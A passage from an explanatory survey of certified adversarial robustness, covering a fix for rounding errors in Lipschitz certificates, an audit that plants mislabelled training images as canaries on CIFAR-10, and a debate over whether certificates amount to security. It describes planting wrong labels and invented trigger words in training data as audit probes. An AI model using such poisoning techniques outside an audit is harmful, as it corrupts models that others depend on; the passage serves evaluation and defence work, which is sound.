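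Murray's repair calculates how far rounding could move the scores, both at the original input and anywhere in the certified region. The lead must then exceed the Lipschitz limit plus both rounding errors. This stricter test rejects every certificate that the searches refuted. It reduces the share of certified images from 95.74% to 95.50% on the unaltered digit model, and from 46.12% to 18.90% on the colour-photograph model. Using measurements from a more precise run of the colour-photograph model raises the latter figure to 32.95%. A computer has checked the proofs behind the repair, but not the Python program that carries it out.

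### Mislabelled training examples as probes

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller chose training images that looked easy to push into another category, replaced each label with the most plausible wrong one, and trained the model. For each of these images whose wrong label the model had learned, they searched for a small change to the image that would restore the right label.

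The tests covered two certified defences on CIFAR-10, one using randomized smoothing and the other a refined form of interval bound propagation. The table shows the results with 1% of the training images (about 500) mislabelled.

| Result | Randomized smoothing | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label learned | 46.8% | 32.8% |
| Right label restored within the test's limit | 26.9% | 31.7% |
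| Right label restored within the certified radius | 0% | 0% |
| Mean radius, ordinary images | 0.449 | 0.0459 |
| Mean radius, planted images | 0.061 | 0.0090 |

The restoration rates include only images whose wrong label the model had learned. The two defences measure distance differently, so their radii aren't comparable.

The audit found no certificate violations, with or without 5% of the images mislabelled. This is consistent with the certificates being sound but doesn't prove it. The planted images had much smaller radii than ordinary ones, which Jung and Szyller interpret as weak spots that average scores don't show. However, a certificate on a planted image guarantees that a wrong prediction stays the same within the radius, so a small radius there isn't clearly a fault. A large radius would mean that the model also mislabels many similar images.

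A similar probe could test whether a model relies on unlisted words. An auditor could add an invented name to some negative training reviews, train the model, and compare its certified accuracy on negative test reviews with and without the name. A large difference would show that certificates can depend on a word the attacker isn't allowed to change.

### Whether a certificate amounts to security

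Cullen and colleagues argue that even sound certificates do not yet make a model secure. An input that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, so a certificate doesn't show whether an attack has taken place. They add that certificates can help attackers by showing where a search would be pointless. They worry most that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections, which they call "security theater". They don't measure how users interpret certificates, but call for research on it.

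The best reply is that a limited guarantee is useful if its limits are clear. Suppose a text arrives with a certificate that covers up to two word substitutions. If an attacker made at most two, the original text lies within the certified set and would have received the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who changed 15 words. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction is protected when the attacker is known to stay within the limit.

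Certified accuracy supports a similar claim about a whole collection, as long as attackers keep to the stated changes. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends certificates for small, measured changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. It argues that nobody can define similarity of meaning formally, so a simpler set of changes has to stand in for it. A model that fails this minimum is unsafe, and one that passes may still be vulnerable to other changes.

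Cullen and colleagues recommend that researchers tie each claim to a specific attacker, a limit on changes and a kind of data. They want certificates to cover more kinds of attack and tests to use realistic data. They also ask researchers to explain what a radius means for a given dataset, for example by reporting whether other genuine examples lie within it. They recommend reporting computing time and memory, publishing code that outsiders can audit, and showing certificates only to people with trusted access. They advise organisations to treat a certificate as one signal among several when assessing risk.

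Although Cullen and colleagues write mostly about images, some of this advice would have exposed the problems with text. A full description of the attacker in the 2019 study would have shown how much of each text was fixed, including the first sentence of every SNLI pair. Public code also helps, because it revealed that the SNLI test kept most unlisted words. Testing attacks outside the substitution list would have shown whether the model depended on words that the list protected.

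A precise claim for CluCERT would have limited the radii to the shortened text, and a realistic test would have compared them with changes to the original. An ordinary attack test also becomes an audit if the evaluator records how many words each successful attack changed and compares that number with the certified radius. Reporting computing time or restricting access to certificates would not have exposed either problem.
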